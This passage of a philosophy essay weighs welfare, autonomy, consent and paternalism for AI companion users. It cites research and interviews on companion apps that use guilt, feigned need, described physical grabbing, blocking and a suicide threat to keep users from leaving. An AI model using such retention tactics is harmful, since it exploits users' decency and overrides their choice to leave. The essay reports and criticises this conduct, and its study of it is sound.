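A test of reflective endorsement is useful if people are much less likely to pass it when the companion is bad for them. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people would pass when the companion is good for them and 40% when it isn't. Passing would then raise the probability that the companion is good for someone from 50% to 67%.

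One test is whether Ben still approves after learning how the bond arose, including how the company encouraged it and what his evenings were like before. This would expose approval that rests on ignorance. But he would still be attached when he learned the facts, so he might be like a mother who recognizes that having a baby at fourteen was a mistake and is glad of the child anyway. We should therefore give more weight to his disapproval than to his approval, because he would disapprove despite his attachment. He should also think it over with someone other than his companion, which is likely to agree with whatever he decides.

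Time away might weaken the attachment, but it also changes the person judging it. After six months without the companion, Ben might have new habits and be glad he left, for much the same reasons that he is now glad he stayed. A few weeks might be a reasonable compromise, if that is long enough for the worst of the distress to pass and short enough for him to remember what he liked. A break would be less useful for Dev, because he would mostly be comparing his companion with silence, which he already knows.

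Ben could also keep the companion while trying other options. His sister could arrange dinner with his old friends every Thursday for three months. Paul would say that Ben may not be able to imagine friendship as a widower until he tries it. The dinners would let him compare friendship with the companion without giving anything up, and he would have had them whatever he concluded.

Someone who hasn't yet started using an AI companion might learn from other people's experience. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can still decide rationally by relying on what others say about its value. One objection is that parents may only be reporting how glad they are that their children exist. An online forum for people who love their companions has a similar problem, and people who have left may be biased the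 other way. Asking both groups how they slept and whom they saw would be better than asking whether they were glad.

Even someone who passed all these tests could be worse off. Like Pettigrew's unhappy parent, Ben might prefer life with the companion at every stage while valuing his life as a whole less and less. We need to ask both how well his life is going and which life he would choose.

### Reliance a person would endorse on reflection

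*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". A user who wants working code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. The situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

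The passage therefore uses two standards, endorsement and interest, which can conflict. Ben might endorse a dependence that is bad for him. The clause about interest suggests that Claude should then avoid encouraging it, but Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives and avoid paternalism. The passage also doesn't specify whether the person should reflect using the values they held before they became reliant or the ones they hold now.

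Claude would find it hard to apply the test in a conversation. Suppose Ben tells it that he doesn't talk to anyone else any more. Claude could ask whether he is happy with that, but his answer would express the approval we are trying to check, and Claude can't arrange a month away or a dinner with his friends. If it remembered that he had talked in the spring about wanting to see them, it could mention this, treating his earlier wish as relevant but not decisive. It would also have to word its question carefully, because if it described his reliance as healthy, he might agree because he trusts it.

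Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it. This doesn't require a verdict on the person's dependence. It seems right for Ben whether or not he would endorse his dependence on reflection. But Ana might find repeated questions about her friends tiresome, and Dev might find them painful.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. We return to such friends because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion. A conversation may not show which motive brought a user back, but a company could study the question across many users. Anthropic could pay a random sample of people who rely heavily on Claude to take a few weeks off, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users, and then ask whether they wanted to go back and how their lives had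 gone without it.

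## Manipulation: welfare-based and autonomy-based verdicts

Chloe's company ran experiments, without telling its users, to find out which messages stopped them from logging off rather than whether they came back for good reasons. Most people would call this manipulation, but it is harder to explain why it counts as manipulation, and harder still to explain why it is wrong, since Chloe is content and no worse off by any measure.

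*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) separates the question of what manipulation is from the question of when and why it is wrong. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's guilt to find out where she has hidden a bomb is manipulating her, but few people would blame him. We should therefore define manipulation before we judge it.

### Getting round reason, trickery and pressure

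Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between persuading people with reasons and forcing them. They disagree about how to define it more exactly.

On one view, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Chloe reads her messages and decides how to answer, so they don't bypass her reasoning that completely. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a looser version, on which manipulation is influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Chloe's case fits this version because she can see the messages but not the testing behind them. However, it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, because their targets usually know what is going on.

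Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery. The manipulator leads someone into a false belief, or into an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, as Iago does to Othello. A user who feels guilty about leaving software alone for the night has an emotion of this kind. But a man who sulks whenever his wife sees her friends may not be tricking her. He makes it unpleasant for her to go, and she may understand what he is doing. Cases like this suggest that at least some manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion.

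In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) suggests a broader definition of manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Sunstein's earlier *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) asked whether the influence "sufficiently" engages that capacity. "Sufficiently" is deliberately vague. Without it, a friend who recommends something in a cheerful voice might count as a manipulator.

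*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation as choosing whatever influence works, with indifference to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Suppose a friend wants you to stay at a party and tells you that the band is about to start, because that is a reason to stay. A manipulator might say the same thing, but only because it was most likely to keep you there.

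### A system that intends nothing

Chloe's company knew what it was testing, but Klenk describes website tools that compare several versions of a page and automatically adopt the most effective one, even if nobody checks why it worked better. A companion could develop the same way, by trying thousands of replies and keeping those that made people stay, without anyone intending to trick or pressure them.

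Most definitions of manipulation are hard to apply to such a system because philosophers usually describe trickery and pressure as things people do on purpose. Graff points out that even the definition of manipulation as hidden influence requires someone to hide the influence intentionally. Sunstein (2015) likewise holds that manipulation requires an intentional manipulator.

Graff considers whether the missing intention could instead belong to the company, its employees or the algorithm, and finds problems with each. A company's public statements are too carefully managed to show what it intends, individual employees may not have foreseen the result, and it is highly controversial whether algorithms have intentions.

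Klenk's view covers the system more easily, because it depends on a message's function rather than anyone's state of mind. On this view, a reply is manipulative if its function is to keep users talking rather than to reveal reasons to them. Graff discusses a related proposal by Jessica Pepp and colleagues, on which an influence is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have a certain effect. Suppose a woman has just been looking enviously at photographs of her friends' nights out when another friend invites her to a concert. Her mood makes her say yes, but he would have invited her anyway. A social media feed that has learned to show concert advertisements to envious people, however, shows them because they work, and Chloe's messages are likewise sent because they work.

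Klenk's view may count too much as manipulation. A companion's jokes don't reveal reasons either, and Klenk admits that generative AI could turn out to be manipulative by its nature. One suggested test is to compare what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The comparison is fairly easy when a tired user says goodbye, because the alternative is something like "Goodnight". It is much harder with a joke, since friends also tell jokes just to please us.

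In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk starts from the victim instead. On this account, someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago had been a robot, Othello would have believed the same lies and had the same complaint. The account therefore doesn't require an intention, but we can't use it to decide whether the company manipulated Chloe until we know what injustice she suffered.

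### What companions do when users say goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which means the app can try to persuade them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

To see how companions respond, the researchers collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. A language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before saying that it was leaving. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% were, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so companions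 evidently can let people go. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of 43% and calls the farewells real, but the results section gives the lower figure, and the users were simulated.)

The researchers then tested whether these replies worked. They asked 1,161 American adults to talk to a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion responded with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

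| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
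| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

A further 3% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiment didn't test. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used several tactics.

All five replies kept people talking. To find out why, the researchers asked participants how they had felt on reading the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after every manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer. Expected enjoyment explained none of the differences. We don't know whether people enjoyed the extra minute once they had stayed, because the questions were about whether it seemed fun to continue.

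The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. After several emotional pleas from the companion, one participant reassured it, "You have been more than enough."

These people had only just started using the chatbot, and dependent users might respond differently. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need an established bond. Guilt didn't explain the effect in the first experiment, but it might matter much more to someone who has talked to the same companion for two years.

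In a last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and said how they would react. People who read that the companion needed the user, or had grabbed the user's arm, were much more inclined to stop using the app than people who read a neutral farewell. The hint had no detectable effect on the inclination to quit, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. The tactic that kept people longest therefore seems to lose the company the fewest users, so we can't expect companies to abandon it because users leave.

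### Companions that resist a breakup

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes what can happen once a user has bonded with a companion. It draws on interviews with 16 people who had begun romances with AI companions as young adults. Most also shared parts of their conversations. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but her companion's response to her goodbye made her "second-guess everything". Another visited her boyfriend and received notifications from her companion asking why she was with someone else. A third woman's companion blocked her when they argued. She used up her free messages trying to win it back, and then had to pay for more.

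In the worst case, a woman tried to leave a possessive companion and it threatened suicide. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

The paper calls such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act for the product's benefit instead of their own. This description closely fits the companion that used up its user's free messages. The suicide threat is harder to classify. It came from a companion that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book. If the model wrote the threat because such a character might say it, and not because threats keep customers, the threat doesn't meet Pepp's condition for manipulation. The company could still be negligent for letting its product send such messages to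 people who are trying to leave.

Participants chose which conversations to share, so we can't tell from these interviews how common such behaviour is.

### Two accounts of the wrong

In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The first, which is Kantian, is that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second is that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so their welfare is likely to suffer if an outsider's choice replaces theirs.

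An autonomy-based account relies on the first reason. It implies that Chloe's company wronged her if it interfered with her ability to choose for herself, whether or not she ended up worse off. The second reason supports an indirect welfare-based account, because it is about what manipulation tends to do. On a more direct version, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it harms the person manipulated.

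According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers defend the direct version, because manipulation sometimes benefits people and still seems wrong. Suppose Ben's companion sulked until he phoned an old friend, and the friendship revived. Ben is better off, but the companion should have suggested the call and told him why. If manipulation were wrong only because it causes harm, we would have no reason to regret the sulking.

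A committed welfarist can accept this conclusion. Sunstein imagines a manipulator who is benevolent, knows everything relevant and never makes mistakes. He agrees that welfarists should celebrate such a person, at least if people don't find out about the manipulation and resent it. But real manipulators are seldom like this. If they had the other person's interests at heart, they could usually have tried persuasion. A company that makes money when people stay online has an obvious motive not to try persuasion.

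### Verdicts on the four users

The table uses the direct version of the welfare-based account because the contrast is clearest there. In the table, all four companions send messages that the company selected because they stop people from leaving. In the last row, Chloe has learned about the testing and is still content.

| User | Welfare-based verdict | Autonomy-based verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Not wrong, if the rest of her life doesn't suffer | Wrong if the messages keep her talking against her own judgement, but she may be able to discount them |
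| Ben | Wrong, because he would be better off with the same companion without them | Wrong, even if he had been no worse off |
| Chloe | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Dev | Not wrong, unless they cost him something he values, such as sleep | Wrong, especially if they play on his having nobody else |
| Chloe, told and still content | Not wrong | Wrong at the time, though she may freely accept later messages |

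Ana's knowledge protects her only partly. She may laugh at a message she recognises as a sales technique, but people can recognise nagging and still give in to it.

The welfare-based verdict on Dev is uncomfortable. Keeping Ben online for another hour might make him miss an evening with friends, whereas Dev would probably have spent that hour alone. The welfare-based objection to stopping users from leaving the app is therefore weaker when they have less to leave for. Many people would think the opposite, that a company should be especially careful with someone who has nobody else.

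Chloe's contentment after learning about the tests may show, on an account such as Christman's, that her attachment is her own, but it doesn't show that the company treated her properly. If a friend confesses that she read your diary, you may not mind, but she should still have asked. Sunstein thinks manipulation often leaves people feeling justifiably betrayed, and Chloe would be entitled to feel that way even though she doesn't.

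### Harmless tricks and harmful honesty

The two accounts disagree about Chloe because manipulation has left her no worse off. They also disagree when open influence leaves someone worse off.

Suppose that, instead of testing messages in secret, Ben's company offers him half price if he talks to his companion every evening. It tells him that customers who accept tend to see less of their friends after a year, and advises him to think it over. Ben thinks for a week and accepts, and by the following summer he has lost touch with everyone. On an autonomy-based account, the company did nothing wrong, because it neither tricked nor pressured him and it told him the main reason to refuse. Someone who objects to manipulation only because of the harm it does should object to this offer just as strongly as to a trick that ended the same friendships. Yet most people would think the company treated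 Ben worse if it tricked him.

Openness alone is not enough to respect someone's choice. If a companion begged Ben to stay while a banner explained that the company uses begging to retain customers, the begging would still put pressure on him. But it would not count as manipulation under a definition that requires manipulation to be hidden. Klenk thinks one reason to reject that definition is that it encourages us to make users better at spotting manipulation when we should be stopping companies from doing it.

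The accounts also measure the seriousness of a wrong differently. In the experiment, the hint kept people about 82 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did. If it worked equally well on Chloe every night, she would lose about eight hours a year:

82 × 365 ≈ 30,000 seconds ≈ 8 hours

For a welfarist, how bad this is depends on what the user would otherwise have done with the time. If she would have spent it scrolling through another app, she may have lost nothing. On an autonomy-based account, she still has a complaint, because she had decided to go and the company set out to change her mind without giving her a reason.

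### Whether an autonomous person would object

Sarah Buss denies that the wrong of manipulation has much to do with autonomy, because manipulators usually leave people to make their own choices and rely on their doing so. Chloe decides for herself whether to answer each message. Buss also argues that an autonomous person need not reject manipulation, because it is common in human life and often harmless or even valuable. Courtship, for example, involves a good deal of it.

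False information or pressure can stop people from doing what they set out to do, even when they make every choice themselves. The participants who kept writing to the chatbot while repeating that they wanted to leave chose to send each message without getting what they wanted. The first argument doesn't account for such cases because it assumes that people are autonomous as long as they can choose.

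The second argument is stronger, especially for Ana. If her boyfriend stood in the doorway and said "You're leaving already?", she would probably be pleased, and it would be odd to call it an attack on her autonomy. She might reasonably enjoy the same line from her AI companion.

Romance also has limits, since a boyfriend who threatened suicide whenever Ana tried to leave would be abusive. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and lovers have different terms from a company and its customers. Ana's boyfriend says the line because he wants her to stay. She would probably feel differently if she learned that he had tried it on ten thousand other women and kept using it because it delayed their leaving by half a minute. Ana may be in a position to accept such messages from her companion because she knows roughly how it works, but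 Chloe is not.

Massimo Renzo's account explains better why manipulation feels like being used. Renzo thinks manipulators exploit our ability to act for reasons and turn it to their own ends. The participants who answered the chatbot's pleas politely were doing what considerate people do when somebody seems hurt, and the pleas worked by taking advantage of that decency. Renzo applies the same idea to manipulation for a person's own good, because the manipulator still imposes an end instead of leaving the person free to decide whether and how to pursue it. On this account, both the sulking that revived Ben's friendship and the messages that kept Chloe online would be wrong.

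It is less clear which reasons a manipulator must stop someone from responding to. If Chloe enjoys talking at midnight and doesn't have to get up early, staying may be what she has most reason to do. Renzo can reply that manipulation may also lead people to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Chloe might have a good reason to stay but stay only because she feels guilty about leaving.

Robert Noggle argues that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, and is bad because mistakes are bad. The mistake can be a false belief, an unsuitable emotion, or giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. This view combines elements of both accounts, since a mistake can make Chloe's life go worse and is also a failure to do what she thinks best. But if staying up another minute is a trivial mistake, manipulating her into it should be a trivial wrong. Yet people who discover that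 somebody has manipulated them often feel violated, even when the mistake did them very little harm.

Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right, not because it involves a special wrong of its own. Chloe may have a right not to be experimented on without her consent, or a right to know what she is paying for. Basing her complaint on one of these rights makes it more specific, and the company can't answer it by disputing the definition of manipulation.

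We can test Gibert's view by changing the case so that the company infringes none of those rights. Suppose Chloe had agreed to the experiments and knew what she was paying for, and none of the messages contained a lie. If it still seems wrong to send her whichever message is most likely to weaken her decision to go to bed, Gibert has to name another right that the company infringed. It could be a right to make that decision without such interference, but that looks very much like a right not to be manipulated.

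### When lost autonomy is lost welfare

So far, Chloe has counted as no worse off, but that assessment leaves out her control over her own choices. Sunstein notes that a conception of welfare can include autonomy and dignity. If autonomy is good for people in itself, as some objective list theorists think, then the secret testing may have harmed Chloe, and both the welfare-based and autonomy-based accounts can condemn it.

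A hedonist would disagree, since on that view losing control matters only if it affects how Chloe feels. On a desire theory, the answer depends on whether she wants to decide for herself when to stop. If she does, the company has frustrated one of her desires even if she never finds out, just as the deceived businessman's family frustrated his. On Sumner's theory, the loss could be much larger, because happiness that isn't autonomous doesn't count as welfare.

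Including autonomy in welfare brings the two accounts closer, but they can still disagree about trade-offs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the messages cost Chloe 2 points of welfare by reducing her control over her evenings, but that the extra conversations bring her 3 points of pleasure. Overall, she gains a point:

3 − 2 = 1

A welfarist should now say that the messages harmed her in one respect but benefited her on the whole, so on the direct version of the account they were not wrong overall. On an autonomy-based account, the pleasure doesn't cancel the wrong, because it wasn't for the company to decide that she should trade control for pleasure. Both accounts now give a reason against the messages, but they still differ on whether enough pleasure could outweigh it.

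Welfare-based and autonomy-based verdicts can also disagree when manipulation increases someone's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. If autonomy matters only as one part of her welfare, the manipulation made her better off in every respect, and she has no grounds for complaint. A defender of the autonomy-based account can say that the friend was right on balance but still interfered with her choice at the time, so an honest conversation would have been better if it had worked.

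A failed attempt at manipulation may leave the user's welfare and autonomy unchanged. Suppose Chloe reads that her AI companion has one more thing to tell her, rolls her eyes and goes to bed. She has lost neither welfare nor control over her evening. Graff could still object that the company put her autonomy at risk, and many people would object just because it tried to manipulate her.

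## Consent and paternalism

If Chloe complained about the secret testing, the company would probably reply that she accepted its terms when she signed up. Whether that is a good answer depends on what makes consent valid and what she agreed to.

### What people agree to when they download an app

Consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, knows the relevant facts and decides voluntarily, without being forced or manipulated.

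All four users almost certainly had the capacity to decide whether to download an app. Ben was grieving, but grieving people make harder decisions than whether to try a chatbot for an evening. Chloe lacked information because nobody told her about the testing. Manipulation becomes more of a worry later. If Chloe's companion begged her to accept the company's new terms, her agreement would count for very little.

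Even valid consent to use an app isn't consent to becoming dependent on it. Strictly speaking, Ana can't consent to her own feelings, because consent gives someone else permission to act. She can permit or refuse the company's part in her attachment, such as storing her secrets or sending her affectionate messages. People who join a climbing club accept that they may fall, but don't agree to let the instructor loosen the rope. Similarly, a user who reads a clear warning about attachment accepts some risk, but doesn't agree to let the company increase that risk by methods the warning leaves out.

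In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson explains that for Feinberg a choice has to be "voluntary enough", and that the standard rises with the size of the possible harm and the difficulty of undoing it. A careless tap on a screen may be voluntary enough for one evening's chat, but hardly for an arrangement that may leave someone unable to cope with a weekend alone. Consent that was adequate in the first week can therefore become inadequate as the bond grows.

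Renewing consent is difficult. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who defended the endorsement constraint) quotes an exception that John Stuart Mill made to the rule that people are the best judges of their own interests. Mill thought a person's judgement deserved less trust when they formed it before having any experience and could not reverse it afterwards. In her first week, Ana doesn't know what it is like to depend on a companion. Two years later she knows, but refusing is harder because she may lose the companion.

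A company could deal with this by asking users for consent several times, perhaps after two weeks and again after three months, when they know something about the bond and most could still leave without much distress. It should also ask before it adopts a new method of keeping them engaged. The company should ask in plain words and not through the companion, because a user would find it very hard to say no if the companion asked whether he still wanted to be together. Anyone who refuses the new method should be able to keep the companion without it, because otherwise refusing will be as hard as leaving.

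Ana seems to renew her consent to the conversation each evening by opening the app, much as couples renew theirs without signing a new form every year. But she can't renew her consent to methods that change without her noticing.

Not everything that is hard to give up calls for this much care. Dworkin points out that someone who decides to learn chess can predict that it will take up free time and be difficult to abandon, but it won't jeopardise their whole way of life. Ana's companion is quite like chess in this respect, while Ben's has taken over much more of his life.

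### Interfering with adults for their own good

Suppose a user's consent is valid, but the dependence is still bad for them. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that this doesn't entitle anyone to make them stop. He thought society may restrict an adult's freedom to prevent harm to others, but "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill had no objection to persuasion, so Ben's sister can still reason and plead with her brother.

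Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than officials do, so interference will usually go wrong. This supports a presumption against interfering, but not an absolute rule, since officials will sometimes be right. The second is that choosing how to live is valuable in itself, even if one chooses badly. Dworkin considers this argument stronger, but thinks it permits some interference to protect a person's ability to go on choosing. Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery.

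In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill gives the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. We may pull him back if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, we should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thought. A user might be in such a state at one in the morning, three hours into a conversation, with a companion pleading for ten more minutes, but is not in one at breakfast.

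Feinberg used the difference between these cases to distinguish two kinds of paternalism. Soft paternalism allows us to interfere when a choice isn't voluntary enough, or temporarily while we find out whether it is. Hard paternalism allows us to interfere even with a fully voluntary choice. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism, at least as a reason for criminal laws.

According to Arneson's summary, a choice is less than fully voluntary if the person made it under pressure, misunderstood an important fact, was in an unsuitable emotional state, reasoned badly or gave it little thought. Later regret doesn't make a choice less voluntary. Arneson imagines young adults who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, although they know that older people tend to regret having started. On Feinberg's view, the decision is still theirs. Ben's sister therefore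 can't justify deleting his app by predicting that he will thank her in five years.

| User | What soft paternalism could justify | What hard paternalism could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nothing, unless she tries to stop and can't | Nothing, because her life is not obviously worse |
| Ben | Finding out whether he is wrong about his friends, or too deep in grief to think clearly | Limits on his use, if they would leave him better off |
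| Chloe | A pause in the tests until she knows about them and decides | Nothing, because she is no worse off |
| Dev | Checking that he knows what other company he could have | Nothing, because he would be left with silence |

Most of what the table allows under soft paternalism is barely interference, since telling someone a fact leaves them free to ignore it.

Ben is the only one of the four for whom hard paternalism has much of a case. Arneson thinks Feinberg was wrong to rule it out absolutely, because some infringements of the right to run one's own life are much smaller than others. A seat belt law infringes it slightly, while a religious government that dictates every important choice infringes it enormously. When the interference is very slight and the good at stake is very large, Arneson thinks it fanatical to refuse absolutely to interfere. This reasoning might justify showing Ben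 an unwanted message suggesting that he phone somebody, but not taking away what he calls the best part of his life.

### Restricting the company instead of the user

A law could forbid Ben from using an AI companion for more than an hour a day, or it could forbid companies from letting him. Ben would notice little difference, but Dworkin puts the two laws in different categories. He calls the first pure paternalism, because it restricts the people it protects. The second is impure paternalism, because it restricts one party to protect another who consents.

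Dworkin argues that the second rule differs from a law against pollution, which stops companies from harming others. People who live near a factory can't choose to avoid its smoke, whereas a cigarette company can harm smokers only if they cooperate, and it can at least reply that none of them is complaining. Dworkin suggests that impure paternalism may even need stronger reasons than the pure kind, because the company loses some of its freedom to a rule that isn't for its benefit.

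Mill worried about the same problem with gambling houses. If people may gamble, it seems odd to punish the man who runs the tables. But he makes his living by encouraging them to gamble, so his advice is not impartial. Mill couldn't decide whether to punish him. He was clearer about alcohol, writing that sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness "is a real evil" and justifies restrictions that would otherwise be wrong.

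A company that earns more the longer Ben talks has a similar interest and more control than a publican. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that companies can monitor how people use a chatbot and change it after release, so they are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms even though they can't perfectly control what it says.

These arguments better support rules about how companies sell companions than rules about whether they may sell them. Mill objected to trade restrictions that make something hard to get because they infringe the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. A rule addressed to a company can still take away something Ana has chosen.

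### Whether a ban on secret tactics is paternalistic

One could argue that banning a secret tactic isn't paternalistic at all. Impure paternalism protects people who consent, and nobody can consent to a tactic they don't know about. On this view, the ban is like a law against fraud.

The argument works for Chloe as things stand. It would be strange to complain that the ban took away her freedom to have a company secretly test messages on her. Dworkin says much the same about laws that make lenders state their true rate of interest. Saying that borrowers had lost the freedom to take out a loan without knowing the rate would stretch the idea of liberty beyond good sense.

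But suppose Chloe learns about the tests and asks the company to carry on because she likes the results. If the law forbids this for her own good, it is impure paternalism. Lawmakers could avoid that by letting informed users opt in. They could also keep the ban for everyone, on the ground that nobody can reliably check which users understand the tests. Chloe would then lose something for the sake of other users rather than for her own good.

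A user could also agree in advance to tricks she won't be told about, much as people do when they go to see a magician. If she ticked a box allowing any tricks without disclosure, and understood roughly how far they might go, a ban would override her choice. Companies would have an incentive to hide such a box in their terms, so we would want good evidence that she meant to agree.

Lawmakers may have non-paternalistic reasons to ban even a tactic that users know about. Dworkin discusses laws that limit the working week. Each worker may want shorter hours but be unable to get them alone, so the law gives workers what they already want. Most users may likewise prefer companions that let them go to bed, but no single user can make a company redesign its product.

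Courts also have their own reasons not to enforce some agreements. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, members of a society may not want to help enforce wicked contracts. That reason would apply even if we rejected paternalism altogether. A judge could refuse on this ground to make Ana pay for a ten-year subscription that her companion had pleaded with her to buy.

Banning the secret use of a tactic is therefore not paternalistic, but banning its open use may be, depending on lawmakers' reasons.

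### Stronger protection and its critics

Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* that people are so often irrational that their choices undercut their own goals. In many cases, she argues, they would get more of what they want if the government stopped them from acting on their decisions.

This argument applies to a user who wants to see friends on Fridays but always stays in with the app, and to the woman who told Chen and Hiniker that she was trying to use her companion less. Dworkin sees no theoretical problem in coercing smokers who want to stop but lack the willpower, because coercion helps them achieve their own goals. The practical problem is that a general rule also restricts people who are happy to smoke. Ana is like them, because her evenings already fit her goals.

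Conly's argument doesn't cover Ben either if he really no longer wants friends. To justify interfering, we would have to say that his goals are mistaken, as perfectionists are prepared to do. They hold that the state may promote valuable ways of living whether or not people want them, and close human relationships are an obvious candidate. If friendship is on the objective list, perfectionists may well be right about what is good for Ben.

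But a council can help without force by paying for choirs, lunch clubs and buses, which make friendship easier and take nothing from Ana. Zhang (2026) similarly argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should explore how to support people seeking social comfort, instead of dealing with AI misuse only on the surface.

Critics of stronger protection can argue that users know their own circumstances better than a regulator does. Dev knows how tired a visit leaves him, and Ana knows how she feels on the mornings after her conversations. A regulator mostly sees averages, and in the month-long British trial, warmer chatbots made no detectable difference to average emotional or social health. Dworkin puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and would rather let two people ruin themselves than unjustly deprive one of liberty. Even the legal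 scholar Thaddeus Pope, who thinks hard paternalism is sometimes justified, requires strong evidence that a restriction will protect people from significant harm. There is no such evidence yet for keeping AI companions from adults in general.

The burden should be heavier still when someone's way of life is at stake. Dworkin contrasts requiring seat belts, which hardly interferes with driving, with banning mountaineering, which could take away something central to a climber's sense of identity. A reminder to log off is like the seat belt requirement, but losing a companion is more like the mountaineering ban for someone who regards it as a partner.

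Being told that one's love is a disorder is also insulting. If a law treated dependence itself as a kind of illness, Ana's friends might start to see hers that way, and she might stop mentioning it to the people most likely to notice if it went wrong. Lawmakers have been very confident before about which attachments were bad for people. Dworkin's list of paternalistic laws, from the early 1970s, includes laws against homosexuality between consenting adults in private. The comparison is imperfect, because those laws kept two people apart and Ana's companion isn't a person.

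### When companions closed in China

China's rules on humanlike AI services, which include a ban on companies inducing emotional dependence, took effect on 15 July 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), ByteDance and Alibaba announced on 3 July that they would close the custom characters on Doubao and Qwen, two of the country's largest AI assistants, by 15 July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million, though many had probably never made a character.

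The companies had other options. ByteDance, for example, still offers characters in a separate app, Maoxiang. But any character in a general assistant could turn into a companion, and 虎嗅网 describes closing the feature as the cheapest way to avoid that risk. The rules may not have been the only reason. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao's notice mentioned only "product adjustment" and quotes an observer who thought poor commercial prospects might also have contributed. Still, lawmakers should expect companies to choose the cheapest way to comply, even when it is hard on users.

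ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and never got to say goodbye. Her account of the separation fits the idea of paternalism: "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents."

Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports the more complicated case of a woman named Chen, who had modelled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Her use became an addiction and made her cling to the past, so she sounds like someone the rules should have helped. When the feature closed, she was overcome with grief. She joined a group of protesting users, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version of the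 character on another platform. None of it felt the same, and she said she would be "very willing to pay" to have the old one back. Losing the companion hadn't ended her dependence, at least in the first weeks.

Reporters are more likely to hear from people who are upset than from people who are relieved, and it is too early to know how these users will feel in a year. But light users will hardly miss a companion, so closures will always be hardest on the most dependent users, the people lawmakers wanted to protect.

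Ben's invented scores show how much this can matter. If p is the chance that he would go back to his friends, his expected score without a companion is 40 + 35p, so never starting would have been better than his actual 50 if p was above 29%. Now suppose that suddenly losing the companion gives him a dreadful first year, with a score of 20, before four years at the usual expected score. Over the five years, removal leaves him better off only if

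(20 + 4 × (40 + 35p)) / 5 > 50

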